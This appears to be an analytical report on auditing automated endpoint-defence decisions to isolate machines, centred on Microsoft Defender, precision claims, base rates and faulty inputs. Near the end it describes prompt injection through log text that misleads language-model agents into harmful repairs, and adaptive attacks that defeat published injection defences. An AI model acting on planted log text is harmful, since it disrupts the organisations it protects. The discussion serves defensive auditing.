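# Auditing a cyber-defence AI that shuts down machines: can its decisions be traced to correct inputs?

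## How automated defence systems decide to cut off a machine

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on each computer in an organisation, records what happens there, flags signs of attack and can act against them. Its strongest actions take a computer out of use, for example by cutting it off from the network. For years, an analyst read the alerts and decided whether they were serious enough to do this. Some products now do it automatically, because an intruder can spread to other machines or start encrypting files faster than an analyst can work through an alert.

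When an automated defence system cuts off a machine by mistake, an employee loses the network in the middle of a working day, perhaps in a hospital or on a trading floor, without anyone having reviewed the case first. Someone may then want to know whether the software acted on true information and whether that information justified the action. How much they can find out depends on how the system gets from the first suspicious event to the cut-off.

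In this report, isolation means cutting a machine off from the network while leaving it running and reachable by the security service. A shutdown decision is any automated decision that takes a machine out of use, whether by isolating it, stopping its processes or powering it off.

### From event to action

A sensor is a small program on the machine that records events as they occur, such as a process starting, a user logging in, a connection opening, or a setting changing in the Windows registry. This stream of events is the telemetry. Detectors, some on the machine and some in the vendor's cloud, each check the telemetry for a particular pattern, such as an office document launching a command prompt, and raise an alert when they find a match. A signal is any single raw event or alert that the system used or could have used as evidence.

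One alert is seldom enough to justify cutting off a machine, because administrators use many of the same tools as intruders. The software therefore next groups alerts that share a machine, account, file or time into one incident, a step called correlation. Microsoft sells a version of the whole process, called automatic attack disruption, as part of its Defender products. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender first merges signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally acts on them. Microsoft contrasts this with older protection that blocks on a single indicator.

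Before acting on an incident, the software decides whether it is an attack and whether confidence is high enough to act without asking. Microsoft says it holds that confidence at 99% precision or better, meaning that at least 99% of positive verdicts are right. After a positive verdict, the software selects an action and a target and sends a command. If the action is isolation, the sensor on the machine carries it out. The last step is release, when a member of staff or a timer restores the connection.

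Before any attack, the customer's settings help determine which machines Microsoft Defender can cut off. The customer sorts its machines into groups and gives each group an automation level. Microsoft recommends the level at which Defender remediates threats without approval. Even at the "semi" level, attack disruption can act without manual approval, and only the "no automated response" level excludes a group from it. If one laptop lost its connection and the laptop beside it did not, the reason may be in these settings rather than in the telemetry.

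Microsoft also changes its detectors over time, through what its documentation describes as continuous cycles of engineering and validation. It tests new detectors in audit mode before a broad release, deploys them gradually and keeps evaluating them in use. The same events could plausibly lead to a different verdict a few months apart, even if the customer changes nothing.

### The actions, and which of them staff can undo

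Isolation is one of several responses, and product names blur the differences.

| Action | Where enforcement happens | What keeps working | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | On the machine itself | The machine, and its link to the security service | Staff release it, or the time limit runs out |
| Containing a machine | On the other protected machines, which refuse its traffic | The machine, and its traffic to unprotected neighbours | Staff release it |
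| Containing a user account | On protected machines, which restrict that account's access | The account itself, which stays enabled in the directory | Staff lift the restriction |
| Disabling a user account | In the directory that holds the organisation's accounts | The machine, but not that person's login | Staff re-enable the account |
| Killing a process | In the machine's operating system | Everything else on the machine | Someone restarts the program, without its unsaved work |
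| Powering off | In the machine's operating system or its power supply | Nothing | Someone switches the machine on again, with its memory empty |

The methods in the first two rows suit different machines. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) gives the example of a laptop in a coffee shop. Isolation works there, but containment achieves little until the laptop returns to the office, because it has no protected machines around it. Containment needs no sensor on the suspect machine, so it can be used on printers, factory equipment and anything else outside the EDR system. For servers that the whole network depends on, such as the domain controllers that check everyone's logins, Defender has a narrower form of containment that blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running.

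Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo all of Defender's automatic actions, but releasing a machine doesn't recover the time lost while it was isolated. Release can also be difficult. According to trackr.live, if a machine sends all its traffic through a virtual private network, isolation also cuts its link to Defender's cloud service, which is presumably the route a release order would take. Microsoft supplies a script that forces the release of machines that stop responding while isolated. IT-Administrator's *Preview* (2026) reports that each script works only on one specific machine and for three days.

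Killing a process or powering off a machine can permanently destroy evidence that a later inquiry would need. Some malicious code exists only in memory and is lost when the machine is switched off, though it may be the best evidence of whether the decision was right. An isolated machine keeps running and continues to send telemetry to analysts, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Isolation therefore preserves the most evidence of any shutdown decision, and it also disrupts the user least.

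### Four kinds of decision-maker

The word "decide" covers very different machinery, and what an investigator can examine afterwards differs with it.

A fixed rule is a condition written by a person, such as "if these two alerts occur on one machine within ten minutes, isolate it". Its reasoning consists of checking whether that condition holds. A trained classifier turns the signals into numbers and combines them into a score, which is compared with a cut-off. Its reasoning is the arithmetic that produces the score, using weights or branching thresholds fitted to past examples. A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, tuned by trial and error to collect reward. Its reasoning is the calculation that assigns a value or a probability to each available action. A language-model agent generates text piece by piece, including commands to search logs or isolate a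 machine. Its reasoning is that text together with the numerical activity in the network that produced it.

Only the first of these contains a reason that a person can read directly. The agent's text also looks like a readable reason, but it may mislead, because a model can write a plausible justification that had little to do with its choice.

Commercial systems mix fixed rules with learned models. Microsoft says its attack disruption methods include graph models (which work on the links between machines, accounts and files), boosted decision trees (many small trees whose outputs add up), neural networks and small language models. Most of these sound like classifiers, and even a language model can serve as one if it only produces a score. The action runs from a playbook, a stored sequence of steps, which is close to a fixed rule. Microsoft does not say which component produces the verdict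 or which one selects isolation over a milder step, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a given decision came from rules and how much from learned models.

Reinforcement learning is not on the list; researchers have tried it for network defence mostly in simulated networks. Agents are closer to everyday use, though they often have less autonomy. Microsoft's *defender news*, a page of the company's product posts, describes a Risk Reduction Agent announced for the November 2026 Ignite conference. The agent draws up plans to protect machines with unpatched software flaws, and the customer must approve a plan before any of it takes effect. Once Defender detects an attack in progress, however, attack disruption applies the same kind of protection automatically.

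### A worked example: QNET

In a post that was online by early August 2026, Microsoft describes one automatic isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs small applications written in web code. Attackers favour mshta.exe because it carries Microsoft's signature and so attracts little suspicion. In this case, it fetched more code from a server the attacker controlled.

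At 09:23:20, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts. One flagged suspicious commands, and the other, a correlation engine, matched the overall pattern to real attacks rather than harmless use of the same tool. The decision to disrupt came 102 seconds later, at 09:25:02. The isolation playbook started at 09:25:16, and by 09:25:28 the machine could communicate only with Defender. QNET's staff took no action during the 128 seconds between the first alert and isolation.

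Microsoft gives three facts as background to the choice of action: the incident involved a single machine, there was no sign of movement to others, and malicious code was already running under the user's account. Given these facts, the pipeline selected isolation as the step most likely to contain the attack immediately. This is the closest the post comes to giving a reason for the decision. Microsoft does not say whether the software computed and weighed these facts or whether the post's writers added them afterwards as description. An auditor would want to settle that before almost anything else.

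The vendor wrote this account to present a new feature, and it omits most of the information needed to reconstruct the decision. It does not give the scores from either detection engine, the weights, or any alternatives that the pipeline evaluated and rejected, such as containing the user's account or killing the mshta.exe process. It also does not mention the model versions, the time of release, or any forensic examination that might have confirmed the verdict.

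The published text gives two different times for when mshta.exe started. The timeline has it running and fetching its payload at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, before any alert. The list of attack techniques has the user opening the file, and mshta.exe starting as a result, at about 09:23:20. If the list is right, Defender caught the attack as it began. If the timeline is right, hostile code may have been on the machine for up to 53 minutes, and the 128 seconds measure the speed of the response to an alert, not the length of the exposure. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, such as a summary that combined two executions, but the published text doesn't contain enough information to tell.

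Microsoft treats activity in a registry key called RunMRU as a sign that the attacker was preparing to persist, meaning to survive a restart. That key ordinarily holds the history of commands typed or pasted into the Windows "Run" box, and an entry there does not make a program start again. Such an entry does fit a different kind of attack, in which a web page tricks a user into pasting a hostile command. The isolation may well have been right either way, but an investigator would need to know which interpretation the system used before concluding that it had read events correctly.

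Microsoft also reports that it saw no further malicious activity after the machine was isolated. This only weakly confirms that the isolation was needed, because a machine without a network connection can't download anything, whether or not an attack was about to continue.

### How far such automation has spread

Microsoft Defender has let analysts isolate Windows machines manually since the Creators Update of Windows 10, according to iTnews, and macOS and Linux machines since October 2023. More recently, in May 2026, Microsoft listed automatic isolation, which doesn't need an analyst, as a preview feature. The isolation is time-limited and affects only machines involved in the incident, and staff can release a machine at any moment. It applies only to end-user workstations that Defender manages, which excludes servers.

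Microsoft's documentation still labelled automatic isolation a preview in June. The QNET post describes it as part of the product, without that label, but Microsoft's round-up of changes in July 2026 lists no general release. Customers can exempt machines entirely, or name programs and network destinations that must stay reachable during isolation. According to trackr.live, program and destination exemptions that a company set up years ago for manual isolation now also apply to automatic isolation, and broad ones would let an attacker connect out of an isolated machine.

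The older automatic actions have a much wider reach. Microsoft opened attack disruption to customers who run only its endpoint product, and according to trackr.live, the automatic containment of machines by their neighbours dates from October 2023. In its posts for Ignite, Microsoft says that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month and stops ransomware in an average of 30 seconds. Those figures cover every kind of disruption, with no separate count of isolations or mistakes. Other vendors, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, also sell endpoint software that can take a machine off the network.

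### What an audit is, and who might ask for one

In an audit, someone other than the party that made a decision examines the evidence against a stated standard and produces a finding that others can check. For a shutdown decision, the evidence is the decision record, which is everything stored about that decision, including its inputs, software versions, scores, action and times.

The operator, which owns the machines, will usually ask first. It wants to know within minutes whether to release the machine, and within weeks whether to leave the automation on. Defender gives the operator's staff an incident page and a list of actions to work from. A regulator of hospitals or power companies would care less about a single laptop than about whether the organisation properly controlled software that can interrupt a service, and would probably want to see many decisions together. An insurer might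 cover damage from an intrusion but not from a false alarm, and would then have to establish which one stopped the work. A court may have to decide who bears the loss, and can sometimes compel a vendor to hand over material the customer has never seen.

These parties will require different evidence. The operator at QNET was satisfied with what it saw. Ben Bredenkamp, group chief information officer at QI Group, told Microsoft that the almost immediate isolation gave his team confidence that they had contained the threat early. A judge hearing a claim for lost business would want the scores from the two detection engines and the raw events behind them. If those records still exist, they are presumably on Microsoft's servers.

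## What "correct" can mean for a shutdown decision

When a hospital manager calls an isolation wrong, the complaint is usually that no intruder was there. A forensic examiner might object to a gap in the log, and a judge might object that the vendor acted on too little evidence. A decision can survive one of these complaints and fail on another, so an audit has to take five questions separately:

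1. Were the signals true? An alert about contact with a criminal group's server is true only if the machine really contacted such a server.
2. Did the system record them completely? The record should hold every signal the system used, as the system received it.
3. Did they cause the decision? A signal can sit in the record without having influenced the verdict.
4. Did they justify the decision, given what people could have known at the time? Later discoveries don't count for or against it.
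5. Did the action turn out well? The answer depends on everything that followed, including facts that nobody could have known.

Truth, recording and causation are matters of fact. To judge justification, someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. Judging the outcome means comparing it with what would have happened if the machine had stayed connected, which nobody observes.

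### Cases where the answers differ

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for setting limits on automated defences, describes an invented case. A defence system detects mass renaming of files on an important application server. Ransomware often renames files as it encrypts them, so the system isolates the server, ends its open sessions and freezes an account that software uses to log in. But the renaming is part of a bulk file migration that the organisation had approved, and the isolation interrupts a service for customers.

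This decision passes most of the paper's audit checks. The evidence is complete enough to reconstruct what happened (the default threshold is 95% of the required items), a qualified person could have overridden the action in time, and staff had a working way to reverse it. It fails one check because nobody had told the system about the migration. These results follow from the scenario's assumptions, and Kang and colleagues did not measure them in a working security centre.

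There is a fair case that the isolation was justified if only the information inside the system counts. But the organisation that deployed the system knew about the migration and could have supplied the schedule. Kang and colleagues take that knowledge into account and place much of the responsibility on the organisation. When the system lacks current information about planned changes, they would let it recommend actions but not take them. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. Counting what the organisation knew suits an audit better, because otherwise an operator could excuse almost any mistake by withholding information from its own software.

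*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines alerts and forensic reports from real incidents handled by the security centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing facility at the University of Illinois. In one case, an intruder had taken over an account and leaked credentials. The network monitor raised two alerts involving the victim's machine that day, but neither was related to the attack, which a user discovered. If software had isolated the machine because of those alerts, it would have cut off a compromised machine on irrelevant evidence. In two other cases, the incident reports credit the network monitor with detecting the attack, but the researchers could not recover the alerts because log entries were missing.

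A trained classifier can also reach the right verdict through an irrelevant feature even when it has good evidence. If most attacks in its training data happened at night, a machine running known malware at 3 a.m. could score above the cut-off because of the hour alone. The malware alert would be true, on record and enough to justify isolation, but it would not have caused the decision. The same classifier might fail to flag the same malware at noon and might isolate a night-shift nurse's uninfected computer. The pattern is realistic because, among the attacks whose starting hour Yang and colleagues could establish, more began outside working hours than within them.

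The table sets these cases beside two more invented ones, in its first and last rows.

| Case | Signals true | Recorded | Caused the decision | Evidence justified it | Turned out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine contacts an address that a criminal group has just given up, and happens to carry an unrelated infection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by luck |
| Software isolates a compromised machine on sound alerts, which later go missing from the log | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
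| Known malware is running, but the classifier reacts to the hour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software isolates a compromised machine because of two unrelated alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software isolates a server during an approved bulk migration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Malware tries to reach a server that closed months ago, and isolation halts a pharmacy's orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

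The likely failures depend on the kind of decision-maker. When a fixed rule fires, its conditions were met, so the cause of the shutdown is seldom in doubt. The shutdown may still be unjustified, because the person who wrote the rule could not foresee every migration. A classifier is more likely than a fixed rule to be right for an irrelevant reason. A reinforcement-learning policy may take an action that earned reward in a simulated network but has little to justify it in a real one.

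A language-model agent can at least look for innocent explanations. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that investigates incidents and raises new alerts. It lists possible explanations, including harmless administrative work, then searches for evidence for and against them. Such an agent might have recognised the migration, but only if it could query data that included the schedule.

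### Why the outcome seldom settles the matter

Isolating a machine prevents the events that would have shown whether an attack was under way. An intruder who has been cut off can't move to another machine, so the absence of further attack activity, as at QNET, is consistent with both a stopped attack and a false alarm.

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran into this problem in a laboratory. They built a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender and attacked it with NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product from their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs had raised the machines' risk scores. Defender then contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions before they produced telemetry. Several runs in a row gave almost empty results. The researchers knew that each attack was real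 because they had launched it, but someone who saw only those results would have had little to distinguish the attacks from false alarms.

The same gap affects claims about benefits. Microsoft says that attack disruption has saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption, but a device was saved only if the attacker would otherwise have encrypted it. It is reasonable to infer this when the attacker has already encrypted neighbouring machines, but the inference is much weaker when Defender intervened before any encryption began.

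Researchers using a simulated network can run the same attack again without isolating the machine and see what happens, so they can score a reinforcement-learning policy on its outcomes during training. A company can't rerun past events on its own network. If it used the same policy there, it would be left with the same doubt as with a fixed rule about what would have happened without the isolation.

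### The evidence that survives, and its cost

Some evidence of an attack can be gathered without letting the attack continue. The most direct is malware on the disk, which remains after the machine is isolated. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at the supercomputing centre through an account with no password. Yang and colleagues put the break-in at 03:42, and by 03:44 the attacker had downloaded three files. An analyst isolated the server at 07:11. About an hour later, outside security firms confirmed that at least one of the files was malicious.

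The server had stayed connected for about three and a half hours, and the network monitor recorded 1,100 alerts on it, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine at the centre in a four-hour window. This left no reasonable doubt about the attack, but the extra evidence came from harm to others, since the attacker was using the server to scan outside machines and guess their passwords. If software had isolated the server at the first alert, someone could still have examined the file, but almost none of the other alerts would have occurred.

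Finding no malware on the disk does not prove a false alarm, since hostile code may exist only in memory. A forensic image, a complete copy of a disk and sometimes of memory, lets investigators look further, but making one takes time and skilled staff. The centre imaged the database server more than a month after the attack, with help from other teams. Across 28 attacks with usable dates, investigation took 53 days on average and up to 253. Even then, the answer could be incomplete. In 227 reports on successful attacks over two decades, investigators identified how the attacker broke in 78% of the time and when the attack started 54% of the time.

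The remaining method is to delay the action on a test sample and watch what happens. Microsoft applies this principle when it tries out new detectors in audit mode, where they log their verdicts without acting on them. Prinos and Brush report that Microsoft's guidance recommends a 30-day audit period for the protection policies that customers deploy themselves. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting times before a response as an everyday policy, on the grounds that acting on every signal wastes money when intruders are rare, while ignoring signals makes detection useless.

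Deferring isolation is a harmful way to test a detector that is already accurate. Suppose an operator withholds isolation from 100 randomly chosen machines and 99% of the verdicts are right. The operator would let about 99 real attacks continue to find about one false alarm. A shorter delay would reduce the damage, but a patient intruder might do nothing during it, and the operator would again see a quiet machine. Limiting the test to low-value machines would also reduce the damage, but the result might not hold for valuable ones.

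### Microsoft's claim of 99% precision

In its documentation, Microsoft defines confidence in automatic action as detector precision, "measured by signal-to-noise ratio", and bases the 99% figure on real production data, but does not give the formula. If the ratio compares true positives with false ones, 99% precision means 99 true positives for every false one. In the post about QNET, Microsoft instead says that Defender isolates a machine only after a high-confidence verdict, and that it maintains this threshold at 99% precision. Precision is a share of many verdicts and does not give the chance that any particular machine was compromised, although a reader could easily conclude from the post that this chance was at least 99% for each isolated machine.

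Microsoft labels the cases itself, using machine learning, correlation across its products and classification led by its experts to decide whether a detection was a true positive. It does not say how many cases a person examines, or how it labels a case if the machine showed no further suspicious activity and nobody found malware. Part of the labelling uses the same general techniques as the detection, so a harmless pattern that triggered a false detection could also cause that detection to be labelled a true positive.

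Yang and colleagues' data contain an example of this kind of error. A router at the supercomputing centre automatically blocked outside addresses whose activity matched high-confidence patterns, and the researchers used these blocks to identify attempted attacks. The most persistent "attacker" on their list, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router.

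Precision also depends on what counts as a true positive. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for companies' AI agents. Analysts labelled 34% of the sessions the system sent them as true positives, 49% as false positives and 17% as true but not malicious, mostly activity by the company's own security testers. Precision is 34% if only malicious activity counts and 51% if every correctly recognised event counts. Microsoft does not say how it would label an isolation during an authorised test or an approved migration.

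Other studies publish the counts behind their figures. Freitas and Gharib report 80.1% precision for their agent, based on 1,088 alerts that customers at 208 organisations graded over 120 days. Tens of thousands of organisations use the agent, so the graders were a small and possibly unrepresentative group, but readers can allow for that because the counts are published. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that combines alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It detected 592 attacks with two false positives, a precision of about 99.7%. With only two errors in 594 verdicts, the usual statistical margin means the true rate could be as low as 98.8%, so the test does not quite establish 99%. Microsoft does not give a count, a time period or a separate precision figure for isolation.

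A single customer can't check the claim from its own experience. If a company sees 20 isolations in a year and the true precision is 99%, it has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. At 95% precision, with five times as many errors, it would still have a 36% chance. Microsoft, which sees far more cases, reports that attack disruption contains more than 81,000 compromised user accounts a month (Microsoft, 2026). If 1% of those actions were mistaken, about 810 people a month would wrongly lose access.

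Even a well-measured precision of 99% would not show that a particular decision was correct, because the errors may cluster. For example, 960 of 1,000 isolations might involve office computers and 40 might involve developers' machines that regularly run unusual programs. If two of the office isolations and eight of the developer isolations are false, precision is 99% overall but 80% for developers' machines. An auditor examining one developer's machine would need the lower figure, and would still have to look at the evidence from that machine. Precision also cannot show why a system acted, because it is calculated only from verdicts and labels. A fixed rule, a classifier, a reinforcement-learning policy and a language-model agent could all have the same precision while acting for different reasons.

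### How rare attacks limit precision

The base rate is the share of all cases that really are attacks. When it is very low, a detector with a small false-alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson (2000) illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick.

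For intrusion detection, let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ (P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I))

This chance is the precision. P(A given I) is the share of intrusions that the system catches, and P(A given not I) is the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagines a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the system catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of about 66%. If it catches 70% of them, precision falls to about 58%. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, precision is around 2% even if the system catches every intrusion.

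The medical test's 99% describes how it performs on people known to be sick or healthy, whereas Microsoft's 99% is a claim about precision, which already includes the base rate. The medical example therefore doesn't imply that most of Microsoft's isolations are false. The arithmetic does show how rarely the system can misjudge healthy machines for Microsoft's figure to hold.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 machines are under attack in some period, and the system catches 90. The ten missed attacks do not affect precision. For 99% precision, the 90 correct isolations must make up at least 99% of all isolations, so the total can be at most 90 ÷ 0.99, or about 90.9. That allows about 0.9 false isolations among the 999,900 machines that are not under attack, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 9 in 10 million.

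Precision also depends on how many machines are under attack, even when the software stays the same. If only 10 of the million machines are under attack, with that same false-positive rate and 90% catch rate, the system correctly isolates nine and still wrongly isolates about one, so precision drops to roughly 91%. With a single machine under attack, it drops to about 50%. A company that attackers seldom target could therefore see much lower precision than Microsoft's average across all customers, even with an identical version of Defender.

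The supercomputing centre's alerts show how much a detection system has to filter out. Yang and colleagues collected 115.6 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from the final 578 days by cause. Only 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning alerts that correctly matched a security event with a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not attacks. The database server incident produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13.

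These figures are compatible with Microsoft's because the 0.01% applies to raw alerts, before anyone combines or filters them, and the 99% applies to final verdicts. Yang and colleagues warn that results from network alerts at one research facility may not apply to EDR.

The centre's automatic router is a closer comparison, because it acted without asking anyone. Its designers made it conservative, and it handled about 6.5 million alerts. Roughly 2.5 million of them (39%) were benign triggers, some from security firms' scans. By a strict definition, only about 61% of the alerts it acted on involved an attack. The share of wrongly blocked addresses may be very different, since one scanner can set off thousands of alerts. Blocking a hired scanner also does little harm, whereas wrongly isolating a computer stops someone's work.

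## Whether the signals were true

An alert can be partly true. Suppose a laptop opens a connection and the defence system reports contact with a criminal group's server. The alert combines a recorded event, the connection, with a claim that the address belongs to the group. A sensor recorded the connection as it happened, but the claim comes from a list that someone compiled, perhaps weeks earlier, so an auditor has to check the two separately. The office router's log may confirm the connection, but only the history of the address can confirm who was using it that day.

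A complete record of the system's inputs can still contain a wrong label. A log that exposes later changes preserves false alerts as exactly as true ones, and running the system again on the stored inputs will repeat any mistake they contain. To discover that a signal was false, an auditor needs information that the system did not have or did not use, such as a second measurement, a maintenance schedule or testimony from the person who was using the machine.

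### How an input goes wrong

An input can be wrong in at least six ways, and one incident often involves several of them.

| Kind of error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A sensor stops reporting, and the software counts zero events | The time each sensor last reported |
| Stale | A criminal group has given up an address that is still on the blocklist | The date of the listing and the later history of the address |
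| Mislabelled | The software tags the security team's own scanner as an intruder | A list of the team's tools |
| Lacking context | Files change names in bulk during an approved migration | The schedule of planned changes |
| Corrupted by a fault | A bad update writes the wrong machine name into every event | Comparison with a source that the update did not touch |
| Produced by an attacker | An intruder sets off alerts so that the defence will cut off accounts or machines | Forensic work on who caused the events and why |

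The last row needs separate treatment because an attacker can keep triggering alerts until they reach the detector's cut-off, whereas faults occur independently of it.

The effect of a bad input also depends on the kind of system making the decision. When a value is missing, a fixed rule may test its condition against a default such as zero. A classifier's software must either fill the gap with a zero or an average or send the case down a default branch, and the resulting score looks like any other. A reinforcement-learning policy may have been trained in a simulator where telemetry always arrived, which would have given it no examples of gaps to learn from. A language-model agent can report that a log search returned nothing, but it can also continue as though the empty result meant that nothing had happened.

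### Missing data at the Hatch nuclear plant

On 7 March 2008, one unit of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically for 48 hours. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) explains the cause, drawing on a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer had installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same, but when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system as well. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut the reactor down.

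A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that the emergency systems had performed as designed and that the malfunction never endangered the plant. Both statements can be true. There is a good argument for treating a missing water reading as an emergency, because an unnecessary shutdown loses two days of output, while an undetected loss of cooling water could do far more damage. The same choice would be hard to defend in EDR, because laptop sensors stop reporting whenever someone closes the lid.

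The decision came from fixed logic, which worked correctly according to the published account. With a perfect record of the safety systems' inputs, an auditor could have confirmed this but would not have known that the water level was normal. Finding that out would have required a separate gauge or the history of a computer on another network.

Technicians at the company already knew that certain computers on the business and control networks could communicate in both directions. They had found this while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it synchronised data in both directions or that a restart would force a reset on the control side. Afterwards, the plant's engineers physically removed every network connection between the affected servers.

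### A faulty file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the request characteristics used in the score.

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of these websites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) dates the start to 11:20 UTC and traces it to a change in one database's permissions, which caused the database to write multiple entries into the feature file. The file doubled in size. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the file then spread to all the machines in the network, where the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded its size limit.

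Nothing in this sequence decided to block the traffic, so it was not a shutdown decision in the sense used here, but one side effect comes closer. Summarising the company's account, stas-in-ops (2025) notes that an older version of the traffic-handling software gave every request a bot score of 0. Low scores mark probable bots on Cloudflare's scale, so a customer's rule that blocked low-scoring requests would have turned away real visitors. As at Hatch, a missing reading was treated as an extreme one. The customer's log could have accurately recorded the score, the cut-off and the action for thousands of wrong decisions.

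Staff made a second error when they "initially wrongly suspected" a huge denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a network), according to chief executive Matthew Prince, quoted in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. They then identified the file, stopped it from spreading and restored an earlier version. According to stas-in-ops, the main recovery took until 14:30 and full recovery until 17:06.

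An attack was a reasonable first guess, because errors across a whole network are consistent with one. An automated system that monitored only the error rate would have had even less evidence pointing to a database permission as the cause.

### Alerts that an attacker sets off on purpose

The failures at Hatch and Cloudflare were unintended. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, examines failures caused deliberately. In the technique it describes, an attacker generates activity that raises an automated defence's confidence to a high level, and the defence then disables the organisation's own access.

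CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes Enriquez's test. He built a small company network, partly on-premises and partly in the cloud, with 18 user accounts and Microsoft Defender's attack disruption turned on. He then simulated an intruder working by hand across several of the accounts. Once its confidence passed the threshold, Defender disabled all 18 accounts in the directory, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain.

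The signals in this test were largely true. Someone was behaving like an intruder, and an auditor who checked the alerts against the raw events would probably have found that they matched. Disabling each account might even look justified when considered on its own, but the harm came from the combined effect of disabling them. Enriquez argues that such systems, even when they read data from the whole enterprise, "do not consistently account for system-level impact" when they act. An auditor who judges each decision separately would miss this, so the audit also has to examine together the decisions that the software made within the same few minutes.

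The evidence comes from one product in one laboratory with 18 accounts, and the published descriptions give no success rate for the technique against well-configured networks. The test disabled accounts and did not isolate machines, although CSO Online presents the paper as a warning about Defender's new isolation feature. The same technique might do less damage through automatic isolation, because that applies only to end-user workstations and expires after a time, but nobody has published a test of this.

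A real incident in the spring of 2025 prompted the research. A user entered a password on a fraudulent website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The company's analysts mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership before someone found that Defender had caused them. The original signal was true and Defender responded as intended, but its response produced new signals that the analysts misread. Another automated tool watching the same machines could have made the same mistake and isolated them.

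Enriquez proposes safeguards in general terms. Governance controls would define who is responsible for automated actions and what limits apply to them. Privilege-aware safeguards would treat an administrator's account differently from an ordinary one. System-level constraints would consider how the actions affect the whole organisation. One such constraint could be a cap on how many accounts the software may disable in an hour. These safeguards limit the harm a false or provoked signal can cause, but they do not make the signals more likely to be true.

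Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave attack disruption on, because opting out gives intruders extra minutes in which they can do significant damage, and to tune it through automation levels and exclusions. It also says staff can undo any automatic action, but in Enriquez's scenario they would need an account that still works. A company that excludes its administrators protects itself against this technique, but the system then won't disable one of these powerful accounts if an intruder steals it. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, says automatic response matters most to organisations with too few security staff, but that attackers can use an unconfigured system to lock out the administrators who would otherwise respond. Such short-staffed organisations are presumably also the least likely to have tuned it.

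### Text in logs that misleads a language model

Logs contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, including file names, web addresses, login names and the wording of failed requests. A fixed rule only compares this text with a pattern, and a classifier converts it into numbers, but a language-model agent takes it in through the same channel as its instructions. An attacker can therefore use this text to describe an intrusion as an authorised test or to blame a healthy machine, and the agent may act on it.

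In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini and colleagues (2025) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. They planted misleading text in the telemetry, which led the agents to make harmful repairs. A security agent does a different job from these maintenance agents, but it also reads logs that outsiders can write to.

Filters against planted instructions help less than their developers' tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against such instructions and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, so the figure applies more to a determined attacker than to a casual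 one. They did not use security logs, so it doesn't give the error rate of any agent that isolates machines.

An auditor can detect a planted sentence more easily than a faulty gauge if the decision record contains the full text that the model read. The auditor can then read the sentence and recognise it as out of place.

### How much a second alert adds

Defence systems guard against false signals mainly by requiring several to agree. Whether those signals could all be wrong for the same reason matters more than how many there are.

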